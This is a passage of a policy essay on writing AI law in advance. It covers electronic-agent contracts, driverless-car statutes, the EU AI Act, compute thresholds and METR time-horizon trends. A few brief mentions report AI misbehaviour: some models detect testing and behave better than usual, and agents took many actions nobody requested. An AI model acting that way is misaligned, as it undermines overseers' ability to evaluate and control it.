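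He also expected people to use conversational "agents". A researcher would explain a problem in ordinary English, and the agent, which was far better at searching databases, would work out how to look for the answer. A lawyer's research program would sometimes produce good arguments she had not thought of. These predictions have come true, though they were safer because he gave no date.

The law has changed much less than the technology. According to *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), an article on the payments news site PYMNTS, AI agents still cannot be legally responsible for anything under US law. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", but the European Commission never proposed such a status. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against treating AI as a person. In 2024,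 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay for wrong advice about a fare from the chatbot on its website, although the airline had argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible.

Solum's question is still relevant, however. In July 2026 Delaware, where many American companies register, was proposing a new kind of corporate entity for autonomous AI agents (PYMNTS, *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*, 2026). An entity that can own assets and buy insurance would answer much of his first objection. His second scenario, in which an AI claims constitutional rights for its own sake, cannot yet be tested.

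### Can computers make contracts?

Allen and Widdison, who taught law at Durham University in England, wanted to know what would happen to ordinary sales. In their main example, a buyer asks a merchant's computer for the price of some widgets. The computer calculates a price with a formula it developed itself, and the buyer orders at that price. The computer accepts the order, sends the goods and charges the buyer's bank account. The merchant never learns that any of this happened.

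Under the traditional rules, a contract needs an offer and an acceptance, and each side must intend to be bound. The buyer's order is probably the offer, so the computer's reply is the acceptance. But it is unclear whose intention the reply expresses, because the computer is not a legal person and the merchant knew nothing about the sale. If the program followed fixed instructions, a court could find the merchant's intention in them, as it would with a vending machine. Allen and Widdison thought this reasoning would fail once a machine could rewrite its own instructions, and that there would then be no contract under existing law.

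Allen and Widdison considered several solutions. Legislators could make the computer a legal person, but people would need to know which computer they were dealing with, and a public register would cost more than it was worth. Judges could relax the rule on intention, since people are already bound by contracts they sign without reading. Or judges could pretend that everything the computer did came directly from its owner, as if the computer were a telephone. Allen and Widdison thought this last approach was unnecessarily harsh because owners would have to pay for freak errors even when the other side could see the mistake. For example, a customer who pays for one drink and gets two from a faulty machine can't claim that the seller meant to give away the second.

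Allen and Widdison predicted the timing poorly. They wrote that computers would "soon" roam the internet looking for new trading partners. Programs did take over much of the trading on stock exchanges, but exchange members agree to common rules in advance, and Allen and Widdison had set that case aside as the easy one. Ordinary shoppers didn't get agents that could buy from unfamiliar merchants until about 2025.

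A dispute in Singapore tested Allen and Widdison's legal analysis. After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange in 2017, a trading firm's program sold ether at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the sales were binding. The judges asked what the programmer had known and believed, and found that he had not been trying to exploit anybody's mistake. They could reason this way because the programs always did the same thing with the same input. An AI agent often doesn't, so the harder half of the problem that Allen and Widdison described remains open.

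### The software-agent clause

American legislators settled much of the question before courts had to. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the technology-neutral model law on electronic signatures, lets electronic agents make a contract with each other. The version on the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* page adds "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". Both the merchant with the widgets and the buyer are therefore bound.

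In their notes, the drafters treated a software agent as a tool and held the person who uses it responsible for the results. This is close to the approach Allen and Widdison had called harsh. But the drafters also took up the article's distinction between automatic and autonomous machines. They thought computers that learned from experience might appear within the Act's useful life, and they left courts free to interpret "electronic agent" accordingly. Because the drafters named the article, the evidence of its influence is clearer than for most of the scholarship on the internet or nanotechnology.

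The clause has lasted well. Every state except New York has adopted the Act, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, and the federal E-Sign Act overlaps with much of it. *From Chatbot to Checkout*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, concludes that the old definition is broad enough to include AI agents and that they can probably bind the people who use them.

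The Act's rule on mistakes fits AI agents less well. A person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can usually cancel the transaction if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she reports it promptly, and she hasn't benefited from the goods. The drafters were thinking of a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a shop's website, but in 2026 the shopper's own agent may be the one that makes the error.

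Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) considers an agent that books a hotel in France for a customer attending a conference in Paris, Texas. It suggests that the customer could use the rule on mistakes against the company that provides the agent. That would require a court to treat the agent as the company's but the agent's mistake as the customer's own, which is hard to justify. The article also considers what should happen if the agent had told the hotel about the conference in Texas. That case is like the faulty drinks machine, and the Act leaves it to the ordinary law of mistake.

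Even so, the rule is affecting how companies design their products. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that companies can't remove the right to cancel through their terms of service, so they ask users to confirm purchases and set limits on spending. It gives this as one reason many shopping agents still don't act entirely on their own.

Some scholars think lawyers are now giving too much weight to the word "agent". In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person and owes that person loyalty. Deborah DeMott, who wrote the standard American restatement of this law, argues in a 2026 article that an AI agent is only "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) welcomes this as a correction to sales talk. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Riedl, 2025) uses agency law to identify what could go wrong but looks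 to software for the remedies. For example, a shop's server can refuse any order that breaks its rules, which may restrain an AI agent more reliably than the threat of a lawsuit restrains a human agent.

Overall, the clause has held up. It established that a contract could exist and left nearly everything else to older law. It also didn't settle whether a shop has to deal with agents. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon's site for Perplexity's users. Amazon relied on the computer crime statute that Congress passed in 1986.

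### Nevada and the driverless car

Self-driving cars are a quick test of how well rules were timed, because legislators acted early and the result is easy to see. In June 2011 Nevada became the first state to pass a law on them, and in May 2012 Google received the first test licence. That September California's governor signed a similar law at Google's headquarters, where the company's co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would be able to use the cars within five years.

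Driverless cars did arrive, but not within the promised five years, which ended in 2017. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the general public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. By spring 2025 it was selling more than 250,000 rides a week in several cities. In Las Vegas, the public could first ride in a driverless car in September 2025, fourteen years after Nevada's law, when Amazon's subsidiary Zoox began offering free trips. Some lawyers shared the early optimism. *From Deep Blue to Deep Learning*, which looked back at Solum's article after about 25 years, expected AI to replace taxi drivers "soon".

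Nevada's early law did little harm, largely because the state kept changing it. The 2011 version defined an autonomous vehicle as one that used artificial intelligence, sensors and satellite positioning, which described Google's prototype. The legislature adopted a more general definition in 2013, and in 2017 it allowed cars with no human driver on board.

Older traffic laws caused other problems. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, thinks AI mostly affects activities that existing law already covers, but he mentions some gaps, such as rules against leaving a car unattended. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but had no driver to fine, and their citation books had no box for "robot". Legislators had anticipated this problem in a 2024 law that lets officers send a notice to the company instead, but it took effect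 only in July 2026.

### A European law organised by use

The European Commission's draft AI Act, published in April 2021, sorted AI systems by what people used them for. It proposed banning a few uses, including some kinds of social scoring by public authorities. Systems for purposes such as choosing job applicants, marking exams or assessing borrowers were "high-risk", so their makers would have to test and document them and allow for human oversight. Makers of chatbots and deepfakes would mainly have to tell people they were dealing with AI. Almost all other systems would face no new duties.

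This was a sensible way to avoid guessing which techniques would succeed. But it depended on the maker of a system knowing its purpose, and a large language model has no single purpose. It can write a poem, summarise a contract or rank job applications, and its developer may never find out how it is used. Under the draft, the company that turned the model into a recruitment tool would probably have borne the duties, though only the developer knew how the model had been trained and could fix it.

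The drafters could have foreseen the technology, because OpenAI had released GPT-3 ten months before the draft, but they did not see how important such models would become. Governments noticed the gap in late 2021 and first proposed leaving general-purpose systems largely outside the Act. In December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, they agreed on a text that would later extend some of the duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose ones. The European Parliament added its own rules for what it called foundation models in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy then argued that codes of conduct would be enough, partly to protect young European companies.

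The negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate them for dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The negotiators thus added a rule about the technology itself to a law the Commission had organised by use.

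The Act came into force in August 2024. Its bans applied from February 2025 and its rules on general-purpose models from August 2025. The high-risk duties, which made up most of the original draft, were due to begin in August 2026, but the organisations writing the technical standards had fallen behind and several governments had not yet appointed anyone to enforce the rules. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the deadline, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

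We still can't test the oldest part of the Act, more than five years after the Commission proposed it. The delay is little evidence about whether the categories were right, but it does count against the timetable, which depended on engineers agreeing in about two years on how to measure things like accuracy and human oversight.

The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. Unlike most of the Act, this rule was written after the harm had appeared. An app called DeepNude was doing this to pictures of women as early as 2019, but the 2021 draft only required people to label deepfakes, which does very little to help the woman pictured. In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, produced sexualised images of women and children on a huge scale. Politicians who had been negotiating about delays and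 paperwork then added the ban. It began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission confirmed in a notice that month.

The drafters were therefore partly right about AI's effects. They foresaw that it would be used to choose job applicants and assess borrowers, but missed a cruder use that was already on sale.

### Where American lawmakers drew the line

Compute thresholds appeal to people writing rules in advance. Nobody in 2023 could say what the next generation of models would be able to do, but larger training runs had so far produced more capable models, and a developer can estimate the size of a run before starting it. American lawmakers also used compute thresholds, but most set theirs ten times higher than the EU's.

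| Rule | Line | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Duties since August 2025; the Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | 10^26 operations costing over $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
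| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations, with more duties for companies whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, after amendments in 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

President Biden's order required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. No known model had reached that threshold when he issued the order. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, a month before Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 3, the first model that the research group Epoch AI estimated to have crossed the threshold. The order therefore ended before anyone could see whether the threshold was well chosen.

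In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give people a false sense of security about smaller ones. He then asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended against using training compute alone to decide what a law covers. It also advised against general measures of a company's size, because a small company can build an influential model. SB 53, which Newsom signed three months after the report, uses both training compute and company size.

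California's law requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns, but it sets no standard for how safe a model must be. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its plan called for. OpenAI denied this. New York's act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but generally gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Both laws face federal opposition, since Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws.

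### Why training compute became a weaker guide

For a standard language model, there is a simple formula for the number of operations in training:

*operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text), using 37 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) for each token. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. In January 2025 the company released R1, a version of V3 with some further training, which roughly matched OpenAI's best public model at mathematics and programming. Under the Act, R1 was not presumed to pose a systemic risk, though some older and weaker models were.

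One reason is that developers keep finding more efficient ways to train. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that rate continued, three years after the negotiators chose 10^25, developers could match a model from the end of 2023 with about a twentieth of the operations. Increasingly capable models would fall below a fixed threshold.

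A second reason is that models began to gain ability after training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On a difficult American school mathematics exam, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o had solved 12% of the problems, and o1 solved 74%. o1 solved 83% when it tried each problem 64 times and gave its most common answer, and 93% when software picked the best of 1,000 attempts. OpenAI got these higher scores without further training by using more computing to answer the problems, which a training threshold doesn't count.

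A third difficulty is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model gains much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. Bommasani and colleagues point out that distillation and training on text written by other models both make it harder to account for the compute behind a model. They add that a compute figure doesn't measure how many people will use a model or what they will use it for.

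The threshold has also become too broad. By Epoch AI's count, developers had released more than 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, whereas only a handful existed when the negotiators chose it.

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these criticisms but reply that the alternatives are worse. Test results would be a better guide to danger, but they are available only after training, and experts disagree about which tests to trust. The number of users is known even later. And if companies can decide whether a rule covers them, many will decide that it does not. New York City has required employers since 2023 to publish audits of certain automated hiring tools, but researchers who checked 391 employers found audits from only 18. Bommasani and colleagues, who cite this research, conclude that compute works best as an easy first filter to find the developers who need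 a closer look.

The European Act can work roughly like that. Its 10^25 threshold creates only a presumption, which a developer can contest. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold after considering other evidence, such as test results or whether at least 10,000 businesses use the model. A panel of scientists can alert it to such models. The claim that training compute would identify the most dangerous models has partly held. Compute still identifies the companies with the biggest budgets, but low compute is no longer a good reason to rule out a model as dangerous.

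### Can legislators fix it later?

Supporters of early rules can concede most of these faults and still think the laws were worth passing. They argue that a statute doesn't have to be right the first time if legislators can correct it, and that passing one creates officials, reports and legal powers that would otherwise take years to assemble. Nevada's experience and parts of the newer AI laws support this. The Commission can change the 10^25 figure without a new act of parliament, and a California department must advise every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to update SB 53's definitions. Bommasani and colleagues would also let officials replace the measure as well as the number.

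Waiting also has drawbacks. Chesterman blames two decades of inaction for the current struggle over social media. But he also thinks the United States fell behind in stem-cell research because it restricted the work too soon.

The nudification ban is probably the best evidence for this view. It applied in all 27 EU countries less than a year after the Grok scandal, while a new European law usually takes several years. Legislators were this fast because they were already amending a law that had definitions, fines and regulators in place.

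But legislators can also use amendments to weaken a law. The amendment that banned these apps also delayed the high-risk duties by at least sixteen months, and companies can use that time to ask for further changes. Rules that depend on one official are even easier to undo. Trump revoked Biden's order, which had taken months to prepare, on his first day in office.

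## What does the record imply for writing AI rules in advance?

Legislators can correct an early AI law, but they work more slowly than AI developers. A bill can easily take two years to get from first draft to entry into force, and the European AI Act took 40 months.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task a model can do. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined a model's "time horizon" as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's earlier estimate was seven months, according to *METR Time Horizons*. The growth over any period is:

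*growth = 2^(months ÷ doubling time)*

| Time from draft to force | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3 times |
| 24 months | 102 times | 11 times |
| 40 months | about 2,200 times | about 50 times |

METR's estimates for the best public models run up to 27 hours, meaning a model can do half the tasks that take a person that long. If the faster rate continued for two years, that would rise to about 2,700 hours, or well over a year of full-time work. At the slower rate, it would rise to about 290 hours, or seven weeks. Either way, a bill that describes what AI can do at the time of drafting will be out of date when it takes effect.

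The trend may not last. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, though it had not slowed by November. The doubling time is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with less certain figures for how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

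METR's tasks are also mostly software problems with checkable answers, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with data on real work inside two AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated task length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

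If the horizon grows a hundredfold, the danger could grow by much less or much more. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that test scores can rank models but can't show how many times better one is than another, and that a small rise in score might reflect a large gain in ability. The danger also depends on who has the model and what defences exist. "Nudification" apps have done a lot of harm, though they don't need to do long tasks.

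### Should legislators act before there is harm?

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes an urgent case for early action. He responds to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up research at the company that makes Claude. By his account, AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was doing some of the research. He thinks AI systems might fully automate their own improvement within a year, which he thinks would probably kill everyone. He points out that the laboratories could stop, or others could stop them.

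If he is right, no amendment passed afterwards would help. But if a ban depends on everyone obeying, one laboratory might carry on in secret, a weakness Reynolds saw in a ban on nanotechnology. The gene-splicing moratorium is the most encouraging precedent for a pause, partly because scientists soon replaced it with graded precautions. That suggests anyone who proposes a pause should also say what would end it.

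People who would rather wait to write AI rules can cite early laws based on bad forecasts, such as Utah's on digital signatures. Most governments seem to be waiting anyway. In *AI*, a newsletter post about reporting by *The New York Times*, Parekh (2026) describes governments' response so far as mostly "debating, drafting and waiting".

Waiting works badly if the first serious accident destroys public trust. Marchant and colleagues give the example of mad cow disease. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the British government assured people that the disease could not spread to humans. When people began to die of the human form, regulators lost credibility for a long time. So a government that waits should at least avoid promising that nothing will go wrong.

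The California report by Bommasani and colleagues takes a middle position and doesn't support any particular bill. It borrows the term "evidence dilemma" from an international report on AI safety to describe the problem that early measures may prove unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may mean acting too late. It argues that legislators can act on evidence other than observed harm, such as computer models, comparisons with past cases and tests in which experts try to make a system misbehave. For example, nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive harm.

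That example is a little too easy, because physicists understood nuclear weapons very well. The report itself says that experts interpret the evidence on AI's worst risks very differently, with some expecting them to be decades away and others thinking large-scale harm could come within months. Its argument is stronger for risks that a laboratory can test, such as whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen. The report also recommends that legislators consider the added risk, meaning what a model lets people do that they could not already do with a search engine.

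In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to improve quickly but to transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace can provide valuable time, but object when preserving existing arrangements becomes a goal in itself. For instance, if AI finds promising drugs faster, clinical trials will hold them up, so they ask whether regulators could make the trials faster and more efficient.

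They also expect powerful models to remain widely available, so they want society to be resilient even when somebody misuses one. They call this the most neglected defence. Most of what they recommend would be useful even if their forecast is wrong. The forecast has mixed support. The public first rode in a driverless car in Las Vegas fourteen years after Nevada's law, but Grok's users produced sexualised images on a huge scale without any institution having to change. And Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that some organisations in America's critical infrastructure are adopting AI before they can do so safely.

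These positions differ much more over bans than over gathering information. It seems reasonable to act earlier when the harm would be permanent and the rule is easy to withdraw, and to wait longer when the harm could be undone and the rule is hard to withdraw. Drafters can't do much about whether a harm is permanent, but they can make a rule easier to correct.

### Start with the law that exists

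In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a telephone call in which a fake voice of President Biden told them not to vote in the state's presidential primary two days later. Within three weeks, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI voices counted as "artificial" under a 1991 statute that already restricted calls with artificial or recorded voices, so Congress did not need to pass a new law.

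Officials can use existing law at once, and legislators can then see which problems remain. American and European regulators dealt with most nanomaterials this way. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend this approach, and suggest that regulators look for gaps in their powers while applying existing law.

The main drawback is that much of this law applies only after somebody is hurt. Damages also do little to deter a company from risking a disaster far bigger than it could pay for. Nuclear power raised the same problem. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, notes that nuclear liability laws often make the plant's operator responsible, cap what the operator owes and require insurance or a government guarantee. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes a similar first step for AI. The US government already requires insurers to price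 hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he would have it require the same for the most severe AI risks.

### Describe the result and leave out the method

In December 2020 the US Congress passed the Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act, named after what was then the leading method of making fake images. Within about two years most of the popular image generators used a different method, called diffusion. This did no harm, because the act only supported research and its text also covered other technologies for faking content. A criminal law limited to generative adversarial networks would have missed most later fakes, while a law against publishing a realistic nude of a real person without consent would apply whatever software made the image.

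Utah's digital signature law failed partly because it committed to one method. Marchant and colleagues describe a similar mistake in European food law. Plant breeders can make a crop resistant to weedkiller by genetic engineering, or by exposing it to chemicals or radiation and picking out useful mutants. The second way is less precise and probably causes many more unintended mutations, but European law regulated the first more strictly.

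Rules about results are harder to apply than numerical limits. A company can weigh a delivery robot much more easily than it can decide whether the robot is "reasonably safe" on a pavement. But numerical limits can be arbitrary. Chander found that five American states legalised such robots in 2017, with weight limits from 50 pounds in Virginia to 90 in Ohio. One company's 70-pound robot was too heavy for Virginia but acceptable in the other four. A limit on how hard a robot may hit a pedestrian would have been closer to what legislators cared about. For AI, legislators could state the result they want in a statute and leave the measurements to an agency.

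### Let an agency change the numbers

In 1999 Apple advertised its new Power Mac G4 as a desktop computer so fast that the US government restricted its export as a supercomputer. Officials had set the limit by processing speed, and ordinary computers had reached it. The president could raise the limit and did so several times, but Congress required a 180-day wait before each increase took effect.

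AI compute thresholds have the same problem, but they are easier to fix where officials can change them without new legislation. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold itself, whereas California's legislature would have to pass another bill. At the faster of METR's rates, time horizons triple in six months and grow a hundredfold in two years, so even a fairly slow agency has an advantage over a legislature, as the gene-splicing guidelines showed.

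But agencies aren't always quick. American agencies, for example, face the procedural hurdles that Dickinson described. After a change of government, an agency can also use its discretion to make a law ineffective. Legislators can guard against both problems by giving the agency a short procedure for updates, requiring it to publish its reasons, and setting limits that only legislators can change.

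### Rules that wait for a trigger

Under a trigger rule, a duty begins only when a stated event happens or somebody observes a stated capability. If Utah's signature law had been written to take effect once 10,000 residents had signing keys, it would probably never have taken effect, and nobody would have needed to repeal it. Legislators can use such a rule to prepare for a development without assuming it will happen.

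There is little historical evidence for trigger rules, but AI companies have tried them voluntarily. Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Bommasani and colleagues recount that in May 2025 the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed those safeguards, so it added them.

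A law that applies above a capability threshold needs a reliable way to tell when a model has crossed it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's estimate of about 12 hours for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the threshold had been 20 hours, that estimate would not have shown whether the law covered the model. Better tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over $1 million. Some models can also tell when someone is testing them, and may then behave better than usual.

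Legislators can partly solve this by deciding who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic applied its safeguards when it could not show that they were unnecessary, and a statute could require the same. Hatz describes a similar principle in nuclear regulation, under which the developer must show that a risk is below a set level. Such a rule would be strict in practice, because developers often could not provide that proof. It suits a short list of very serious dangers but would be too strict for ordinary software.

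### Require reports before restrictions

Davies found that American officials had too little information about new chemicals to demand more of it. Legislators can avoid this problem by first requiring companies to report what they make, what tests they have done and what has gone wrong. Reporting has to be compulsory, since the voluntary American scheme for nanomaterials missed about 90% of these materials. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of tobacco companies, which suppressed research on the dangers of smoking and so left smokers with less chance to make an informed choice.

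Companies may also hold back the most useful facts. Anthropic let METR study it closely but could remove any nonpublic information from METR's report. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose Anthropic's cuts, but readers can't check most of the reasoning. A law could require that a regulator receive the full report in confidence, as regulators already receive drug companies' trade secrets.

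A regulator could also receive too many reports to read. Parekh writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which AI agents did things nobody had asked for. One of the studies Hatz reviews recommends that developers decide in advance which kinds of events they will report, and a legislature could make that decision itself.

A more basic objection is that reporting an incident does not prevent it. If the first serious incident were a catastrophe, reporting it within 15 days, as California's law generally requires, would be of little use. Reporting is a good first step for harms that start small and repeat, but rare and very large harms need some duty that applies before release.

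### Sunset clauses and fixed reviews

Utah has written a better early law since its digital signature act. In 2024 it passed a statute that required some businesses to tell customers when they were dealing with AI, and that would expire after a year. In 2025 legislators narrowed the duty and extended the law to 2027. A sunset clause is meant to make legislators review a law in this way, even when nobody is campaigning for changes.

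It can also end a law that almost everybody supports. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to renew a programme that protected American chemical plants from terrorists. One senator objected, and the programme lapsed. AI companies that dislike a law would only have to block its renewal, which is usually easier than repealing it.

Marchant and colleagues suggest a compulsory independent review as an alternative to a sunset clause. The law stays in force, but somebody has to report regularly on whether it still makes sense. A review seems better for protections against severe harm, while a sunset seems better for rules that depend on a guess about the market. Five years is a common interval for either, but probably too long for any rule that includes a technical measurement.

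### Rely on soft law

Soft law is the quickest kind of rule to write, and the 1974 gene-splicing moratorium suggests that it can work in a small profession that depends on public grants. But Make Sunsets and He Jiankui showed that such norms do little to restrain those who don't need their colleagues' approval. Most AI developers are private companies in fierce competition, so soft law alone is a weak protection.

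Voluntary codes work better with a statute behind them. In 2025 the European Commission published one that gives developers of general-purpose models an easy way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, but still has to obey the Act. California similarly made safety plans compulsory after leading companies had begun publishing them voluntarily. This approach lets engineers work out the details first, but companies also decide how demanding their plans are and can choose ones that are easy to follow.

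### How far can history guide AI law?

AI differs from the other four technologies in three ways. First, it was already in wide use when legislators wrote most of the rules for it. Pendleton and colleagues describe it as becoming integral to how critical infrastructure works. For much of AI, lawyers therefore no longer have to guess whether it will arrive or who will want it, and earlier authors made many of their mistakes on those questions. They can study actual disputes, where their record is much better. But by Collingridge's reasoning, AI is already getting harder to control. A government that wants to restrict AI in power stations has to deal with operators who depend on it.

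AI also changes faster than the older technologies. Nanotechnology lawyers could wait ten years for Congress to amend the chemicals law, and the problems Davies had described were still there. An AI law that took ten years would probably address the wrong systems. This strengthens the case for describing results and updating numbers. Hatz also suggests that the most relevant historical analogy for AI might change faster than researchers can study it.

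Finally, AI may cause irreversible harm, and the four cases give little support either to people who expect it to be safe or to people who expect disaster. None of the four produced a catastrophe, but they are too few to tell whether that was because the dangers were small, because the rules worked or because of luck.

Many scholars therefore turn to nuclear weapons, and Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from them for AI. In 1946 the United States proposed to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because, according to one of these works, it would have locked in American dominance. A worldwide AI agreement that preserved one country's lead could fail for the same reason. Other lessons transfer badly because AI software is easy to copy and harder for inspectors to detect than uranium, and because private companies lead its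 development. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful, partly because it shows which nuclear policies would not work for AI.

Several of these works suggest controlling advanced chips instead, since they are physical objects and few companies make them. That could slow the training of new models, but it would do much less about a model whose developer has already published its weights, the numbers that let anyone with suitable computers run it. Agencies and legislatures can change their rules later, but neither they nor the developer can recall the copies. Any safety test the law requires therefore has to come before the weights are released, even though regulators know least then about how people will use the model.
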